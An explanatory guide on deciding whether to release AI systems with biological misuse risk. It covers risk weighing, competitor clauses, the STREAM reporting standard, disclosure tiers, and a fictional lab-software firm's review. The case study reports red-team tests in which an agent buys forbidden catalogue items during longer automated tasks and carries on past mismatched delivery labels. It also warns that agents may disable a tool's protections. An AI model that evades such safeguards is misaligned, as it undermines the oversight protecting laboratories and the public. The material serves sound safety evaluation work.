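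A release condition has to be specific enough for someone to notice when the company breaks it. An auditor could check "The security lead reads 50 flagged sessions every Friday and can suspend any account", but "We will monitor use closely" is too vague to check. Conditions that limit a severe risk must be in operation on launch day.

A single model can need two release decisions, because a company can release it to vetted users and also offer the public a more restricted version. R&D World reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share identical weights. General users get Fable, which reroutes life-science queries, while selected American organisations can use Mythos through an invitation-only verification programme that Anthropic developed with the U.S. government.

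Vetted release can also be a first stage. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to the original Mythos so that they could fix weaknesses in their software, and released Fable to the public two months later. SecureBio considers this a success, but says it was improvised and depended on a single company's choice. Two months would probably help less in biology, because a new vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

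Delay makes sense if the company knows what it is waiting for, such as a specialist's test of one feature by a set date. Otherwise, pressure from the sales team will probably end the delay without any new evidence. Refusal is the right choice when no available safeguard would make the risk tolerable, and it can apply to one feature rather than the whole product.

The company should also decide in advance what happens if evidence is missing or the decision-makers disagree. If the default is to release, people who want the launch can benefit from leaving a test unfinished.

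### Weighing the residual risk

Even good safeguards leave some risk, and the company has to ask what releasing the system would change:

added risk = risk if released − risk if not released

added benefit = benefit if released − benefit if not released.

When a company subtracts the risk that existing products already pose, it should also subtract the benefit they already provide, though companies are tempted to skip the second step. Suppose an AI laboratory assistant would save each customer 200 hours a year, but a rival's assistant already saves them 180. If the company argues that its product adds little danger because the rival's is already on sale, it should also accept that its product saves each customer only 20 more hours a year.

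The two results are hard to compare, because nobody can confidently estimate the probability of a biological attack. It is more practical to rule out any option that would exceed the company's risk limit, then choose among the rest by their benefits. Suppose 90% of the expected legitimate use would come from institutions the company can verify. Restricting the product to them would give up about a tenth of the benefit and exclude anonymous users, who are the hardest to trace. The company can tell that this restriction is worthwhile without knowing the probability of an attack. If half the legitimate users were hobbyists or small clinics with no recognised affiliation, the choice would be much harder.

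A large benefit is a poor reason to release a model that exceeds the risk limit, since people outside the company would bear most of the harm. The strongest case for an exception is a model that could speed up vaccine development during an outbreak. Even then, the company could provide much of the benefit by giving vaccine laboratories access first.

### If a competitor has already released something similar

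Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an AI Lab Watch blog post, quotes their wording as of August 2025.

OpenAI said it could adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that another developer had released a highly capable system without comparable protection. It would first have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards because it would add little to the risk, but would acknowledge the overall danger and press the U.S. government to act. Google DeepMind said its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted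 similar ones. xAI had no such clause. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

The argument for these clauses is that a restriction achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, but it still hinders honest researchers. Customers may also move to the less careful company. The AI Lab Watch post criticizes developers on other points but accepts part of this reasoning. It holds that a developer only needs to keep its model from adding to what people can already do with open-weight, poorly protected or stolen models.

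Critics reply that such a moving baseline can hide a growing danger. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn of this "ratcheting" effect in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting test results. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would not prevent ratcheting, because OpenAI could keep that promise with weak safeguards if its rival's were even weaker.

A second product can add risk even when the first has the same abilities. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on any one service, and the safeguards fail independently. With three services available, the attacker's chance of getting past at least one is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). The extra services would add no risk only if the attacker could already use an equally capable system without working safeguards.

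The critics are right that a rival's hosted product is a poor baseline for judging added risk, because the rival may fix or withdraw it next week. An open-weight model is a more lasting baseline, since nobody can recall the copies. A start-up that has tested such a model and found that its own product adds almost no further risk has a fair case for lighter restrictions. A frontier developer has a weaker case, because its release may become the baseline that everyone else uses.

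### What the record should contain

The record should let someone who was not involved understand why the company made its decision. It starts with the exact version of the system, its tools and settings, and the groups who will use it. It then sets out the misuse and accident scenarios, the baseline, and the results that the company agreed in advance would change its decision. The evidence should include failed and abandoned tests, because a record of only the final round of tests can make a fragile safeguard look reliable.

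The company should record the residual risk in plain language, the options it rejected, and the name of the person who accepted the risk. The record should include objections in the objectors' own words, an owner and a date for each condition of release, and the events that would reopen the review.

Much of this will be too sensitive or too detailed to publish. The public version is usually the system card, which some laws now require in some form.

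### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to show developers what a system card should disclose about chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, non-profits and AI companies. The first version has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Number of criteria | What a report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The actor and danger that the test concerns, scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question |
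| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how well graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts, tools and computing time used |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, margins of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or why there is no human comparison |
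| Interpretation of results | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time available to consider the results, and any disagreements |

A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, half a point for each where it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. The information must be in the report itself, so a developer cannot leave the human scores for readers to find in another paper.

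The last group is the most useful for release decisions. A developer should say how long its safety team had to consider the results before launch, because a team given two days may miss problems it would have found in two weeks. It should also describe notable disagreements. In a sample answer for an imaginary company, three of eight safety staff dispute the risk rating, an outside panel supports the majority by two votes to one, and the executives keep the rating but schedule the next review earlier.

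The three-page template saves some of the work. A developer fills in the first part once, with the misuse scenarios, model versions, usual test settings and overall conclusion, then completes the second part for each test. Much of the template is fill-in-the-blank sentences, including one for the results that would have justified a higher risk level. A small firm could copy that sentence into its own record even if it never publishes a system card.

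STREAM covers question sets and similar benchmarks but does not fully cover uplift trials or expert probing, which may provide the most important evidence. It also grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for an honest account of a bad test or a dangerous model.

### How published reports have measured up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 23 criteria apply to any one test, because some are only for certain kinds of test, such as those graded by humans or those graded automatically. Of the 23, eight were met in full by at least one report, another eight were met only partly, and seven were not met by any report.

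Individual reports scored lower than that combined result. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test. Claude 4's report scored at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Gemini's at most five of 19.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on an early form of the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its predecessor, o1. That form asked for a single correct answer, which hid o3's improvement. When SecureBio later used the test's harder standard format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

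None of the reports included a sample question, a full account of how the developer drew out the model's abilities, or an explanation of which results would have overturned its conclusion. OpenAI has since partly addressed the last gap by publishing an indicative threshold for each of its GPT-5.6 tests.

All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so they are poor evidence of how companies report now. Reed and colleagues also helped write the standard they applied, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their sample was better than average. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compared seven developers that July, listed more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and none for DeepSeek's R1.

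### Who may see the results

Detailed reporting can create an information hazard by giving an attacker something useful, or an attention hazard by alerting people to a possibility they had not considered. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts the contents of a report by who may see them.

| Tier | Audience | Typical contents |
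|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general method, models tested, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations and a harmless sample task |
| 2 | Trusted networks, including government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full misuse scenarios, detailed methods and interpretation, and general techniques for improving the model's performance |
| 3 | The developer and others who need the information to act, such as an evaluator or security agency | Specific weaknesses in a model, its training data and private test sets |

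Test results can change an item's tier. For example, the name of a tested model is normally public, but it may have to stay private if the tests found a serious, unfixed weakness. The Forum suggests sharing such findings more widely once the weakness is fixed or after a set period, such as 12 months.

Some experts want more disclosure when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because others need to check the claim and publishing the results is less likely to help an attacker. If the model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level, so outsiders would see the least evidence when a wrong decision could do the most harm.

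Under STREAM, a developer can withhold sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, which publishes a statement about them. The statement provides little assurance if the developer chose a friendly body or gave it only a summary. The body should therefore state what it saw, how long it had to review it and which claims it checked.

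*model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests sharing evaluations privately and perhaps publishing a small, partly random selection with transcripts. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples. In biology, hazardous details would have to be removed before publication, preferably by an outside evaluator rather than the developer.

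Secrecy also protects commercial interests. The Forum, whose members are AI developers, gives both proprietary concerns and the risk of misuse as reasons for keeping training data private. For each omission, a company should tell readers whether the reason is security or commercial interest, and who outside the company has seen the omitted material.

### A review from start to finish

Larkfield is a fictional firm with 60 employees whose software helps 400 laboratories track their samples and stock. It wants to add an agent that runs on a licensed general-purpose model and can call another company's protein-design tool and order supplies. The suppliers and all the numbers are also invented, but similar products exist. The biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) describes Anthropic's launch of Claude Science, a workbench for scientists with more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors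 for fields such as genomics.

A product manager answers the screening questions in 40 minutes. The agent can design biological sequences and place orders, so it needs a full review. A literature-search function uses neither ability and relies on a model its developer has already reviewed, so it can go ahead.

The review team writes three scenarios. In the first, a technician who has bench skills but cannot program uses the agent for design work that would otherwise need a specialist. In the second, a stranger who knows little biology gets into a customer's account. In the third, an honest user's agent orders the wrong material or plans a larger experiment than the laboratory has approval for. For the first two, the team compares what the person could do with the agent to what the same person could do with a free chatbot and openly available design software.

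The team also sets a warning level before testing. If the agent raises technicians' success on a harmless design task by more than 10 percentage points, Larkfield will hire an outside biosecurity specialist and will not offer the agent to the public. A non-executive director keeps a dated record of the warning level so that nobody can change it later.

**Evidence from the suppliers.** The model's system card describes version 3.1, but Larkfield has licensed version 3.2. The developer confirms in writing that the two versions scored within two points of each other on its biology tests, so Larkfield does not repeat those tests. The developer also says that the model could help novices if its filters were off, that the filters are active on Larkfield's account, and that nobody has tested the model with this protein-design tool.

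Published research does not fill that gap, since Lee and colleagues tested agents only on the first steps of using such tools. The tool's supplier says its software rejects certain requests, but Larkfield gives this claim little weight because the Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may bypass or disable such protections.

In its own test, Larkfield asks 40 technicians to design a brighter version of a harmless fluorescent protein on a computer. Of the 20 who use the agent, 14 succeed (70%), compared with five of the 20 who use the free tools (25%). The uplift is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 70. The trial is too small to measure the effect precisely, but the whole interval is above the warning level.

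For the ordering function, the team marks some harmless products in a test catalogue as forbidden and tries to make the agent buy them. The safeguards stop 97 of 100 attempts in ordinary conversation, but only 62 of 100 when the purchase is one step in a longer automated task. Larkfield therefore stops relying on the model to block purchases, and its ordering software now holds every purchase until a named person at the customer's laboratory approves it. In a repeat test, the software holds all 100 orders, although the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

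**Accident checks.** With all safeguards switched on, the agent advises on 60 routine projects, and a retired biosafety officer grades its advice. The agent recommends the right level of containment for 53, is too strict for four and too lax for three. All three lax answers involve unusually large volumes. Larkfield changes the agent so that it always asks for the volume and refers anything above the laboratory's approved limit to the biosafety officer there. In five of 30 simulated projects, the agent carries on after a delivery label fails to match the order, so Larkfield adds an automatic stop that the agent cannot override.

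The technicians' results mean that Larkfield must now hire a specialist as an outside reviewer. Its usual security consultants could start tomorrow but employ no biologists. Larkfield chooses someone who has assessed a protein-design tool before, pays her a fixed fee for six days' work and agrees that she can publish a summary. Like SecureBio, she asks for a version of the model without safeguards. The developer refuses, and she says so in her report.

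She reruns 20 randomly chosen tests and gets the same result in 19. She also finds two problems the team missed. The team had considered only infectious agents, but the design tool can also work on toxins. And 11 customers are contract laboratories that share their accounts with clients, so Larkfield does not know who those users are.

The non-executive director questions the specialist without the product team in the room. The head of sales wants to open the agent to everyone, arguing that free tools already do the same job. The trial contradicts this, since only a quarter of the control group succeeded with those tools. Delaying the whole product would also be hard to justify, because 340 of the 400 customers are institutions that Larkfield can verify within a month. The director decides on each function separately.

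| Function | Decision | Conditions or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Release | The developer's existing review covers it |
| Protein design | Vetted users only | Verified institutions, no shared accounts, and toxin design switched off |
| Ordering routine supplies | Release with conditions | A named person approves each order, and Larkfield checks a sample every week |
| Ordering DNA | Delay | The specialist must first test the approval step with a supplier that screens its orders |
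| A version without logs, which two customers requested | Refuse | Larkfield could not detect misuse or investigate an accident |

The logs have to cover whole tasks, including tool calls, code and data access.

The director signs a statement of the residual risk, acknowledging that a vetted employee could still use the agent to do harmful design work faster, that Larkfield cannot estimate how likely this is, and that the firm is relying on its own logs, the developer's filters and DNA suppliers' checks. The record includes the objection from the head of sales. The approval expires after six months.

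Larkfield publishes its methods, the trial result and the trial's limits. It sends the details of the ordering failures only to the model's developer and the specialist, and gives the accident results to its customers' biosafety officers.

### What reopens the review

Larkfield's approval covers the product as the director saw it. Six kinds of event would reopen the review before the six months are up.

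| Event | Example at Larkfield | First response |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | Engineers want to connect the agent to a laboratory robot | Leave the robot disconnected until reviewers have tested the combination |
| Fine-tuning | Engineers train the model further on customers' protein data | Repeat the design and safeguard tests, since the training could affect both |
| New user group | The sales team wants to offer the agent to community laboratories | Write new scenarios and reconsider how to verify users |
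| Failed safeguard | An order goes through without approval | Switch off ordering and search the logs for earlier failures |
| Incident | A technician reports an exposure after following the agent's advice | Direct the technician to medical care, keep the logs and warn customers doing similar work |
| New evidence about the model | The developer decides that the model is more capable than its tests suggested | Check which parts of the decision relied on the old finding |

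Different people will hear about these events first. Engineers will know about a new tool, but a report of an exposure may reach only the support desk, and a notice from the developer may sit unread in the contract manager's inbox. Larkfield should name someone to watch for each event and authorize them to switch off the affected function during the review.

The expiry date accounts for changes that nobody notices. Users often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so STREAM recommends that developers forecast how performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months for an open-weight model. A six-month approval for a hosted product fits the shorter forecast period.

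Larkfield also has to plan for losing access to the model, which happened to Fable's users under the American export controls. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to act. If Larkfield's supplier withdrew its model just as suddenly, the agent might switch automatically to a backup model that nobody had reviewed with the design tool. Larkfield should review the backup in advance or let the agent stop working.
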